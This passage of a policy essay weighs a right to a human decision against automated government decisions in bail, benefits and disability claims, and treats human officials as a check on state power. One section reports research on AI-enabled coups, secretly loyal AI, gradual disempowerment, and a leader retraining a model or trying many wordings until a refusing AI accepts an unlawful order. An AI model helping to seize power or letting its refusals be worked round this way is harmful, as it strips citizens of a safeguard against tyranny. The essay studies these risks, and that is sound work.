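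A bail example shows why such a right can conflict with minimising errors. Suppose that jailing someone who would have come to court does four times as much harm as releasing someone who will not. If *p* is the risk that a defendant misses court, jail does less expected harm only when

*p* > 4 × (1 − *p*),

which means a risk above 80%. A defendant with a 70% risk should therefore go free. Software designed to make as few mistakes as possible would jail him, and it would be right in seven out of ten such cases. A government that takes the right seriously may have to accept more errors in order to avoid the worse kind.

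The right also helps people who cannot prove a mistake. A jailed defendant can never show that he would have come to court, but he can show that the software ignored his sick child or that its estimate was too uncertain to justify jail. To do this he needs reasons for the decision and a way to contest it, but he does not need a human decision-maker. Cen and Raghavan explicitly apply their right to machines as well as to people who use them. In 2022 they thought people were better than machines at taking account of unforeseen facts, but that advantage has shrunk now that a language model can read a letter about a sick child.

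### Someone who can answer for the decision

Another argument is that when the state uses force against someone, a person must be able to justify it and take responsibility for it. The philosopher John Tasioulas thinks debates about machine judges concentrate on results and neglect whether anyone can explain and answer for them. Seth Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if members of the political community can determine that its holders are using it properly, so officials owe explanations to the public as well as to the person affected. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means understanding decisions well enough to respond to them and defend one's own interests. According to Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights*, lawmakers who support a right to a human decision also cite automated decisions' lack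 of accountability and democratic legitimacy.

A judge who jails a defendant before trial can say that she considered his case and thought it right to detain him. If software makes the decision, the minister who approved the software can defend the choice to use it, and its designers can explain how they trained it, but none of them has judged that this defendant should be in jail.

Answerability requires a person with the power to correct the decision. An official who takes responsibility without that power is only someone to blame, like the junior staff in Green's examples. But the person who answers for a decision need not have made it. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they have never seen, and a government could likewise name an official to answer for everything the software decides in a district, provided that official could change the results. Tasioulas himself does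 not conclude that machines may never replace judges.

If an official can overrule software that is more accurate than she is, many of her corrections will be mistakes, as they were for most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied. An authority can limit the damage by requiring a specific reason for each change, such as a false record or a document the software did not have. The official can then answer for the decision because she had the power to change it and can say why she did not.

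This argument is strongest when the state detains someone or takes their property. Refusing a first application for a housing allowance is less clearly coercive, although the applicant may lose her home as a result. In such cases Vredenburgh's argument is more useful, because a person needs to understand a decision that shapes her life whether or not it coerces her.

### Empathy without a human decision

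Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, distinguishes listening from deciding. He expects software to make government more accurate and consistent, and thinks existing American law can largely accommodate it. But automated government may lack empathy. Software that reduces both errors and costs will usually pass the *Mathews* test, so the test won't ensure empathy.

Coglianese opposes a right to a human decision because it would preserve the faults of human decision-makers for the sake of one virtue. He cites a 2011 study which found that the 15 most active judges in one Social Security Administration office granted disability benefits at rates ranging from less than 10% to more than 90%. He suggests that courts instead consider a right to human empathy. Where important interests are at stake, an agency would have to offer people contact with someone who listens to and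 helps them, while the software decides.

Automation might free the necessary time. One study found that US federal employees spend on average 2% of their time communicating with customers and other people outside their agencies, which is less than an hour a week. If software handled the files, immigration officers could spend more time with applicants. But a government could instead dismiss the officers and keep the savings.

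Sympathy from someone who cannot change anything may also be of little value. A claimant facing eviction might find a kind official with no authority more frustrating than a letter. The proposal is better if the listener can help without deciding the claim, such as by finding a missing document, correcting a record or asking for a payment while the claim is pending. Such an official may also improve accuracy, because people sometimes tell a patient listener facts that the forms did not cover. Although courts cannot make officials feel compassion, they can order an agency to provide an appointment with someone who has time to listen and access to the file.

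### Winning before the machine and losing before a human

We can test these arguments on the case of the woman who shares a house with her lodger. Suppose the office now has much better software, which correctly finds that she does not run a joint household and is entitled to an allowance of €250 a month. But an official insists on deciding the case himself. He notices that she and the lodger share a car insurance policy, concludes that they are a couple and refuses the claim.

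She got a human decision, but she lost €3,000 a year that the statute gave her. Participation does not justify this loss, since she could have explained her situation to the software too. Answerability gives her someone to hold responsible for a wrong decision, but she would have preferred a correct one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can say that their principle concerns how a community should govern itself, so one bad result does not refute it. She could fairly reply that she should not have to lose the money for the sake of the community's principle.

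The case shows that a right to a human decision must belong to the claimant. An official who wants to decide has no such right, and should not be able to replace a correct favourable result with his own opinion. An authority could let officials change the software's decisions only in the claimant's favour, unless they have new evidence against her. Similarly, in many countries a court may not increase a criminal sentence when only the defendant has appealed.

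#### Who may waive the right

If the right to a human decision exists for the claimant's benefit, she should be able to decline it and accept the software's decision. The consent exception in Article 22 of the GDPR partly recognises this. Shany points out that human rights are inalienable, meaning that nobody can lose them through status or conduct. This would rule out a general surrender of the right, for example as a condition of registering for benefits. But it need not prevent someone from choosing software for a single claim, just as a defendant with a right to a lawyer may represent himself.

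The choice between a human decision and a software decision is only free if the two options are comparable. Someone who is about to lose her home will accept the software's decision if it takes a day and the human one takes ten months. An authority that wanted to get rid of human decisions could do so by employing too few people to make them.

If the right protects something public, such as a community's self-government, it is less obvious that one person can waive it. American federal courts treat jury trial partly in this way, since a defendant who wants to be tried by a judge alone normally needs the prosecution's consent and the court's approval. A legislature can also remove a statutory right for everyone, but it should defend the removal as its own policy, because the people affected have not consented.

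#### Who bears the extra errors

Claimants who choose an official over a machine can impose costs on other people. At the error rates from the start of this section, 1,000 people who choose officials will receive about 60 wrong decisions instead of 10. If half of the errors are wrong refusals and half are wrong payments, the choice leads to 25 more of each. The additional refusals fall on people who chose the risk, but the additional payments, at €3,000 a year each, cost taxpayers €75,000 a year.

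A wealthy state might consider this reasonable in order to respect people's wishes. But if the office is allocating scarce public flats, 25 households that qualify will have to wait because others asked for a human. In bail cases, a defendant who chooses a judge accepts a higher risk of being wrongly jailed, and the additional wrongful releases may lead to crimes against people who had no say in that choice.

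A rule that officials may only help the claimant protects her from wrong refusals but does not prevent wrong grants to others. Huq suspects that the right to a human decision appeals to people partly because they overlook the harm wrong grants do. He contrasts Catherine Taylor, whom a background check had wrongly flagged, with an imaginary "Elizabeth Taylor" who does not qualify but persuades the reviewer that she does. A right to choose an official over a machine is therefore easiest to defend for benefits that everyone who qualifies receives, and hardest where a wrong decision in one person's favour seriously harms someone else.

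### The four rights without the accuracy argument

Accuracy is still a reason for the other three rights, but a weaker one. Even the better software gets 10 claims in 1,000 wrong, and the people who made those claims need to be given reasons so they can recognise the mistake, and an appeal so they can correct it. In the table, a justification "survives" if it supports the right just as strongly when software makes fewer mistakes than officials, and "reverses" if it then counts against the right. A dash means the justification has little bearing on the right.

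| Justification | Human decision | Reasons | Being heard | Contesting the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Reverses | Weakens | Weakens, unless the software needs the person's evidence | Weakens, but still helps when people bring new evidence |
| Participation | Weakens, because software can respond to arguments | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Role reversal and mercy | Survives, mainly for criminal punishment | – | Survives as a chance to ask for mercy | – |
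| Judgement of the individual case | Weakens, because software can consider unforeseen facts | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Answerability | Weakens to a person who can correct the decision | Survives | – | Survives |
| Empathy | Reverses, on Coglianese's view | – | Survives, with a human listener | – |

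## Human officials as a limit on state power

Arguments from dignity, answerability or the risk of error concern how the state treats one person, but another argument for human officials concerns what a government can do to everyone. A government that needs thousands of people to carry out an order cannot be sure they will obey, and has to consider this before giving the order. Software removes much of that uncertainty. The argument would hold even if the software never made a mistake, because it is about orders that a government should not give at all.

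### How refusal slows a government down

Suppose a minister wants to stop the benefits of people who took part in a protest. In an office run by people, different officials have to draw up the list, close the files, and answer the telephone when the payments stop. Many will realise what is going on. A few may refuse, more may work slowly or find an exception for a claimant they pity, and one may call a journalist. A minister who expects this has to either drop the plan or win the staff over first, which gives courts and the opposition time to react. If software runs the office, the minister needs only the few people who can change the code, and the change reaches every file at once.

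An order is more likely to leak when more people are needed to carry it out. If each of 200 officials independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With five engineers, the chance is about 5%. Officials don't act independently, however. One refusal can encourage many more, and a general expectation of obedience can prevent anyone from refusing.

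Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week, which would have taken 400 clerks if each could have prepared 50. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the department about false debts in 2017. But the notices did not depend on her work, so she could not slow the scheme down.

### Martial law in Seoul

South Korea's martial law crisis is a well-documented case of officials holding back. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled parliament, declared martial law at 10:28 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Parliament can demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to prevent a vote. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers followed around midnight, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law.

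According to the Constitutional Court's findings, translated in Korean TOPIK's *South Korea's Court Impeaches President Yoon Seok-yeol* (2025), Yoon told the commander of the army's special forces, among others, to break down the doors of the legislature and drag out the people inside. Soldiers had broken windows to enter the building, but they did not remove the lawmakers. The commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said a few days later that he had considered the order clearly illegal and had not carried it out. Lawmakers, some of whom had climbed over the walls, voted to end martial law, which was over about six hours after it began. The court removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none (Won, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, 2025).

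Yoon argued that martial law had done no harm because it was so brief. The court did not count this in his favor. It found that parliament had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

The soldiers' reluctance is better evidence than a general claim about human nature, but it does not show that officials can be relied on. The police chief closed off the parliament after Yoon telephoned him six times. The court later removed him as well as Yoon, because he had followed orders that he clearly knew were "unconstitutional, unlawful", Newsday reported. The soldiers' reluctance mattered because crowds and lawmakers used the time it gave them. An official who quietly closes benefit files is also under less pressure to ask whether an order is lawful than one involved in using armed force against a parliament in full view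 of the public.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from single orders to the whole relationship between a state and its citizens. It rests on four premises:

1. States serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and not only because of elections.
2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost all these roles.
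3. Rivalry with other countries, lower costs and the wish for control will push governments to use it. AI officials, if the government controls them, take no bribes, build no power bases of their own and have no convictions that lead them to challenge authority.
4. The economy and culture will not correct the state, because the same pressures are reducing human influence there.

Votes and protests could gradually count for less without anyone planning it, even if crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve. In the worst case, people could lose even the means to meet their basic needs.

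States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, which is evidence that governments respond to the people they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where the need to educate the population helped bring about democracy two generations later. But Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, so institutions that already work can survive a weaker dependence on taxpayers.

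*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption matters less for the part of the argument about officials, because a government could automate its police and benefit offices long before machines did most of the work in the economy.

### AI-enabled coups

Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that can happen without anyone intending harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers deliberate attempts by one person or a small group to seize power. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Such AI could be openly loyal to a leader, it could be secretly loyal to someone else, or a few people could keep its most dangerous abilities to themselves. The first two dangers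 also require governments or armies to have put AI into important posts.

Forethought argues that established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that replace soldiers could obey one person instead. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening, so the army would not have to be fully automated.

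A leader can also remove checks on his power without a coup, and this case is the closest to ordinary automated decisions. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax authority can audit 5,000 of a country's million businesses each year. With software it could examine all of them, and a president could have it pursue only the newspapers that criticise him. Every penalty might be correct, so a human who reviewed each one separately would uphold it. Only someone who knew how the authority had chosen its targets could see the abuse.

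### Obedient officials

Both accounts treat human reluctance as an important safeguard, but people have often obeyed orders. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men in *Ordinary Men* (1992). Before the battalion massacred some 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland in July 1942, its commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task. Only about a dozen stepped forward at first.

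The discretion that lets an official spare a protester also lets officials refuse orders that are just and turn away people they disapprove of. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because she did not want to give them to same-sex couples, who had recently won the constitutional right to marry.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more reliable source of refusal in law-following AI, which is designed to refuse illegal actions even when its principal orders them. The paper contrasts this with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their principal into trouble. It accepts that a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" protects against tyranny, and that henchmen would weaken this protection.

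O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a disrespectful prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but if the warden were an AI, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff did not know the note was false, and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI from certain government posts unless it demonstrably follows the law. They are sceptical of banning government AI altogether, because citizens would lose its benefits, foreign rivals might use it anyway, and governments may need trusted AI to supervise other AI.

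A law-following AI would have clear advantages over the men in the police battalion Browning studied. It would have no career to protect and no comrades to disappoint, and testers could carefully check in advance how it responds to thousands of unlawful orders.

### Who controls the software

An AI system designed to refuse unlawful orders can limit state power only if the person giving the orders cannot change, replace or deceive it. A president cannot retrain 10,000 soldiers overnight, but he might have a model retrained or switch to a more compliant one. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for verifying that AI agents will obey the law before they receive government power. People the leader does not control would have to repeat that check after every update. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that AI may not follow the law by default, because developers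 cannot yet guarantee that it will respect any given set of limits.

Copies of one model also fail on the same inputs. If a model refuses 99% of all wordings of an unlawful order, a leader who can privately try 100 of them has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, assuming the attempts are independent. He can then send that wording to every copy. Forethought recommends using AI from several providers for military systems, and keeping and reviewing logs, which could expose such attempts.

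Some developers train their models to refuse in this way. In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its model Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that people usually reserve conscientious refusal for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. Lawfare published a different objection, that a real constitution limits a ruler to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. Anthropic wrote the text and trains the model, so the public depends on the company to follow its own rule.

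The law may also be unclear or unjust. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may give contradictory orders, and Forethought admits that it is not obvious what AI should do then. If Australia had legalised income averaging, law-following software would have sent every notice, whereas a human official might have held some back. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude weigh abuses of power that existing laws fail to prevent, but this gives a private company influence over how a state applies its own statutes.

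### A shared good and an individual right

Even if human officials are a valuable check on state power, a right to a human decision is a poor way to preserve that check, because people use the right one case at a time. An office could automate its decisions, keep only a handful of people to review disputed ones, and still respect everyone's right. Those reviewers could do little to stop an unlawful programme, and they might lack the skill to recognise one.

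Waiver is a further problem, because the person who gives up a human decision bears almost none of the loss. Suppose a million people each have a claim. A human decision costs each claimant €200 in delay, but every claim decided by an official makes the state slightly harder to abuse, which is worth a tenth of a cent to each of the million people.

| | Cost of delay per person | Benefit of the shared check per person | Net result |
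|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone insists on a human | €200 | €1,000 | +€800 |
| Everyone accepts the software | €0 | €0 | €0 |

Each person still does better by accepting the software, since she saves €200 and loses a tenth of a cent. But if everyone accepts it, each person ends up €800 worse off. Nobody can measure the benefit of human officials this precisely, and it may appear only when their number passes some threshold. The same problem still arises whenever individuals can sell their share of something that protects everyone.

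### A duty to keep people in certain offices

A legislature could instead require the state to keep human beings in particular posts, whatever individual claimants prefer.

| | Right to a human decision | Duty to keep human officials |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The person affected | The state, in advance |
| Can a claimant waive it? | Usually | No |
| Does it help people who are unaware of a decision? | No | Yes |
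| Main weakness | Covers only disputed cases | Needs someone to enforce it |

The case for requiring human officials is strongest where they arrest people, use force, order surveillance, prosecute or run elections, and much weaker where they calculate housing allowances. The requirement need not make decisions less accurate, because software could calculate a tax debt while human officers remained responsible for seizing property.

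Human officials would do little to limit state power unless there were too many of them for any leader to replace easily, they could see what the wider programme was doing, and they were protected when they refused orders. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, but that it is unclear how far civil servants have a right to do so. To deal with officials like Kim Davis, the Kentucky clerk who refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, the law could let a colleague take over after a refusal, so that one official could only delay an order. The order would still fail if hundreds refused it.

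A duty to use human officials is harder to enforce than an individual right because it isn't owed to any one citizen. One solution is to let people invoke the duty in their own cases. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the US Supreme Court gave a financial adviser a new hearing because the government had not properly appointed the official who judged him. He did not have to show that the official had decided wrongly. Similarly, a court could set aside a machine's seizure of someone's property because the law reserved that task for a person.

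Competition between states could also undermine the duty. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more burdensome a rule is, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that comply may fall behind those that do not. The pressure is greatest in defence, where refusing to adopt a better system can look irresponsible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might therefore insist that its adversaries keep human control of their forces. An agreement to that effect would also protect citizens from their own governments, but only if inspectors could distinguish soldiers who are free to refuse from those who merely confirm a machine's decisions.

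## Replacements proposed for a right to a human decision

A duty to keep people in sensitive posts does little to help someone when software refuses their benefit claim. Scholars who reject or doubt a general right to a human decision have proposed other ways to protect such a person, and four of these proposals can be tested on one case.

A former bus driver with multiple sclerosis claims a disability benefit. He can hardly walk on bad days, but his medical examination took place on a good day, and software refuses the claim. Overall, the software makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the office's caseworkers, but it makes twice as many as they do for people whose symptoms come and go.

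| | Claims | Software's errors | Caseworkers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable conditions | 900 | 27 (3%) | 90 (10%) |
| Conditions that come and go | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| All claims | 1,000 | 47 (4.7%) | 100 (10%) |

The driver does qualify, so his refusal is one of the 20 errors. The office publishes only the totals.

### A well-calibrated machine decision

Huq, who found no general justification for a right to a human decision, tentatively suggests a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. The driver could demand that the office correct a system that fails this test, and a court would examine the data and the results. Huq leaves the details, including whether the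 driver would also get his benefit, for later work.

The litigation over Idaho's budget tool shows what evidence such a claim needs. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the state had discarded most of the past records behind the tool because of errors, and one region was substantially under-represented in what remained. The state replied that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. The judge thought so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control. The state also argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge answered that "averages do not negate specifics". The state had never checked how many people received too little.

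It took the plaintiffs four years and thousands of pages of filings to get that far. The court awarded them $400,234 in lawyers' fees, not counting work on the motions it was deciding. Sixteen people had sued on behalf of about 3,600, so the fees came to roughly $111 per participant, but hardly anyone could risk the full amount over a single benefit. Claims under Huq's right would therefore mostly have to be class actions. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) warns that these become harder when AI treats each person differently. If claimants each get different questions from a language model, they may have no common fault to challenge.

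Even a successful test of the system might not help the driver. Suppose the software gives each of the 100 people with fluctuating conditions a 20% chance of qualifying, and 20 of them do qualify. Its estimates for this group are perfectly calibrated. But the office refuses everyone below 50%, so it refuses all 100, including the 20 who should have received the benefit. (A system that gave every claimant in the country the same average chance would also be calibrated, and useless.)

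The 20 differ from the other 80 in how often their bad days occur, which the office's data do not record. Cen and Raghavan call this partial observability and list three other reasons why a model fails particular people: too few similar cases in the training data, a model too simple for the pattern, and a change in the population since training. An expert who tested the software could find that it wrongly refuses 20 people in this group, but could not tell from the same data which 20.

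The driver could argue that records without this information are flawed training data. The office would answer that its software performs better than its caseworkers overall and as well as any product on the market. An industry standard will not help him if every product handles fluctuating conditions badly.

### People before, after and above the process

The Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl objects to a single rule for fields as different as consumer credit, health care and public services. His 2025 paper, *Should we ban automated decisions?*, proposed replacing broad bans with targeted ones and with human involvement at other points. People affected would help shape the system before it makes decisions and could challenge individual decisions afterwards, and someone would regularly review the system's overall effects. His 2026 paper keeps this structure of people "before, after,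 and above the loop", where the loop is the decision process.

The most detailed version is a 2023 blueprint for employers that Adams-Prassl wrote with four colleagues. Employers would have to consult workers' representatives when they buy and configure management software. A worker could get a written explanation of a decision, discuss the facts with a competent person, have a human review the decision, and have it corrected if the facts or reasons were wrong or unlawful. Employers would assess the software's effects on working conditions every year and publish the assessment, except for confidential details.

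For disability benefits, consultation might have prevented the driver's problem, because an organisation of people with multiple sclerosis would have known that one examination reveals little about the illness. After the refusal, the driver could learn that the software had relied on that examination and show the reviewer a diary of his symptoms. A court could check fairly easily whether the office had consulted anyone, given reasons, provided a review and published its assessment, without having to decide how accurate the software is.

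The proposal is harder to apply to the state than to employers. Many workers have a union or a works council, whereas benefit claimants have no elected representatives. The benefits office could choose whom to consult and then ignore the advice, and it would be assessing its own software. The 2023 blueprint deals with similar problems by giving workers' representatives access to data and the right to sue. A legislature could give disability organisations the same powers.

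The proposal also replaces less of the right to a human decision than its author's criticism suggests, because review by a person after the decision is one of the three established forms of that right. Adams-Prassl and his colleagues would even keep a human in the original decision when an employer dismisses someone, arguing that officials can take a short list of decisions seriously but will rubber-stamp a long one. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. A comparable rule for benefits might cover ending an existing payment but not the driver's first application.

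### Testing, audits, logs and publication

A hearing about one claim may never reveal a mismatch between the code and the law. In "Technological Due Process", Citron (2008) argued that quality control could partly replace the adversarial procedures that automation makes ineffective. The authority would have to look for mistakes itself instead of waiting for a claimant to prove one.

One tool for this is an audit trail, a log of the facts and rules behind each decision. Citron and Ryan Calo wrote in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that people struggled to challenge early automated benefit decisions because the systems kept no such record. A log would show that the driver's refusal rested on a single examination. Testing would reveal the wider pattern only if the testers looked for it. A random sample of 100 decisions would include about ten people with fluctuating conditions and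 errors in two of their cases, which would be easy to dismiss as chance. Re-examining 100 decisions from each group, at $300 apiece, would cost $60,000 and find about 20 errors among people with fluctuating conditions and three among the others.

Authorities have little reason to test their automated systems voluntarily. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argues that even large, well-funded agencies lack incentives to audit themselves, and that courts should treat testing and error rates as central to due process. In Idaho, testing the state's budget tool during a lawsuit could have produced evidence for the other side. A programme manager testified that the state had always intended to test the tool but had received legal advice to stop while the lawsuit continued.

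Some of these duties are now law. Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions requires federal departments to assess a system's impact before using it and to publish the result. Under the postponed rules of the EU's AI Act, authorities that use high-risk systems will have to keep their logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an appeal takes a year.

Evidence on compliance is discouraging. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. In Idaho, the court ordered regular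 tests and eight years later appointed a special master, an outside expert who supervises compliance, to speed up work on the replacement system, according to the ACLU of Idaho.

A court can easily check whether an authority carried out a required test. But unless the law provides otherwise, the driver can demand only the published results. An authority could also fulfil its duty by publishing a single error rate of 4.7%, which would be accurate but hide the fault that affected him.

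### Choosing between a person and a machine

Lobel argues for "automation rights", meaning a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, when it outperforms people. She wants lawmakers to compare AI and people on their results, the number of people they can serve, how well they can explain decisions, how easily others can trace their failures, their capacity to improve, and who is liable for mistakes. In some circumstances she would prohibit human intervention. Her model is aviation, where planes may fly as little as 1,000 feet above one another if they have sufficiently accurate instruments and use the autopilot.

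A right to a machine decision would need some limit on officials' power to overrule it. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore ignore AI advice when it would help them most. He recommends that decision-makers commit in advance to following the AI. A claimant with a stable back injury would benefit from such a rule, because software errs in 3% of cases like hers and caseworkers err in 10%.

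The driver would be better off with a caseworker, but he cannot know this. The software is more accurate in the published totals, so if given the choice, he would reasonably have picked it and doubled his risk of a wrong decision. A court enforcing a right to the more accurate decision-maker would have to decide whether to compare the software and caseworkers for all claimants or only for people like him.

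Letting claimants choose can also give people with good advice more accurate decisions than everyone else. Suppose half of the 1,000 claimants have an adviser who knows which decision-maker suits their condition, and the other half choose at random. The advised claimants receive a wrong decision in 3.7% of cases and the others in about 7.4%. There are 55 errors in total, compared with 47 if the software decided every claim.

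In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, Pasquale (2021) objects to letting people trade away the right to a human decision at all. He imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let software monitor their social media and stop their benefits, without appeal, when it classifies them as able to work. The US Supreme Court held in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) that the government cannot avoid due process by writing weaker procedures into the law that creates an entitlement. Pasquale thinks it is less clear whether the government could do so through a side deal. Several American states already let unions waive the due-process rights of public employees.

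His example combines surveillance, a machine decision and the loss of any appeal, and much of the harm comes from the surveillance and the missing appeal. A choice that cost nothing and preserved reasons and appeals would be easier to defend. Pasquale would still reject it for significant disputes, because he considers a human decision a core feature of due process, along with a chance to explain one's case, an explanation of the decision and an appeal.

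### The driver's claim under each proposal

| | Errors | Delay | Cost | What the driver learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated machine decision | May lead to a better system for everyone | Probably years | Lawyers and experts, shared in a class action | How the system performs, but perhaps not why it refused him |
| People before, after and above | A reviewer can correct his refusal | Depends on the number of reviewers | Consultation, yearly assessments and a review of each disputed case | The facts and reasons behind his refusal |
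| Duties on the system | Testing can prevent similar errors | None if testers find the fault before he applies | Low per claim | Error rates, and his own log if the law gives him access |
| Choice of decision-maker | Halves his risk if he picks a caseworker | The caseworkers' queue | Two parallel services | Only what his chosen decision-maker has to tell him |

Of these, a review after the decision is the most likely to get the driver his money reasonably soon, but it does not help the other 19 people unless they also ask for one. Testing could help people like them in future. In an office with 100,000 claims a year, the $60,000 test would cost 60 cents per claim. Once the office knew about the gap, it could send everyone with a fluctuating condition to a caseworker, which would reduce errors from 47 to 37 per 1,000 claims. This is a better result than claimants get by choosing for themselves,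 and they would not need advisers. Some people would also get a human decision because testing had shown that they need one, without a general right to it.

### A claim of one's own

Defenders of individual rights reply that a claimant who is refused cannot enforce a duty that the system's operator owes to the public. Testing the system next spring would not help the driver pay his rent now, and if the office skips the test, a regulator may complain but he cannot. This objection is strongest against duties to test and publish, but it also applies to Huq's right if a court can only order improvements to the system.

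In his companion article *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, Huq argues that the important choices about machine learning concern the design of whole systems, so lawsuits about individual decisions are a poor way to control them. He prefers regulation in advance combined with collective litigation afterwards. This is persuasive for the missing data on fluctuating conditions, which no single claimant could have discovered, but less so for a claimant whose diary would quickly settle his case.

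The two kinds of protection are compatible. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) wanted regulators to test scoring systems and wanted individuals to have a meaningful opportunity to challenge the results. Citron's original proposal also would have replaced individual procedures only in part. A legislature could connect the two protections by giving claimants a remedy when an authority neglects its duties. For example, if the office had not tested its software on fluctuating conditions, it might have to pay the driver until it had re-examined his claim with his own evidence.

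The defenders' reply shows that the driver needs a claim of his own, but not that a human has to decide it. Software might also ask about his bad days and act on the answer. Pasquale insists on a human because he thinks the state owes people a decision-maker who can feel what losing a benefit means. His argument would apply even if the software had asked the right question and granted the claim.
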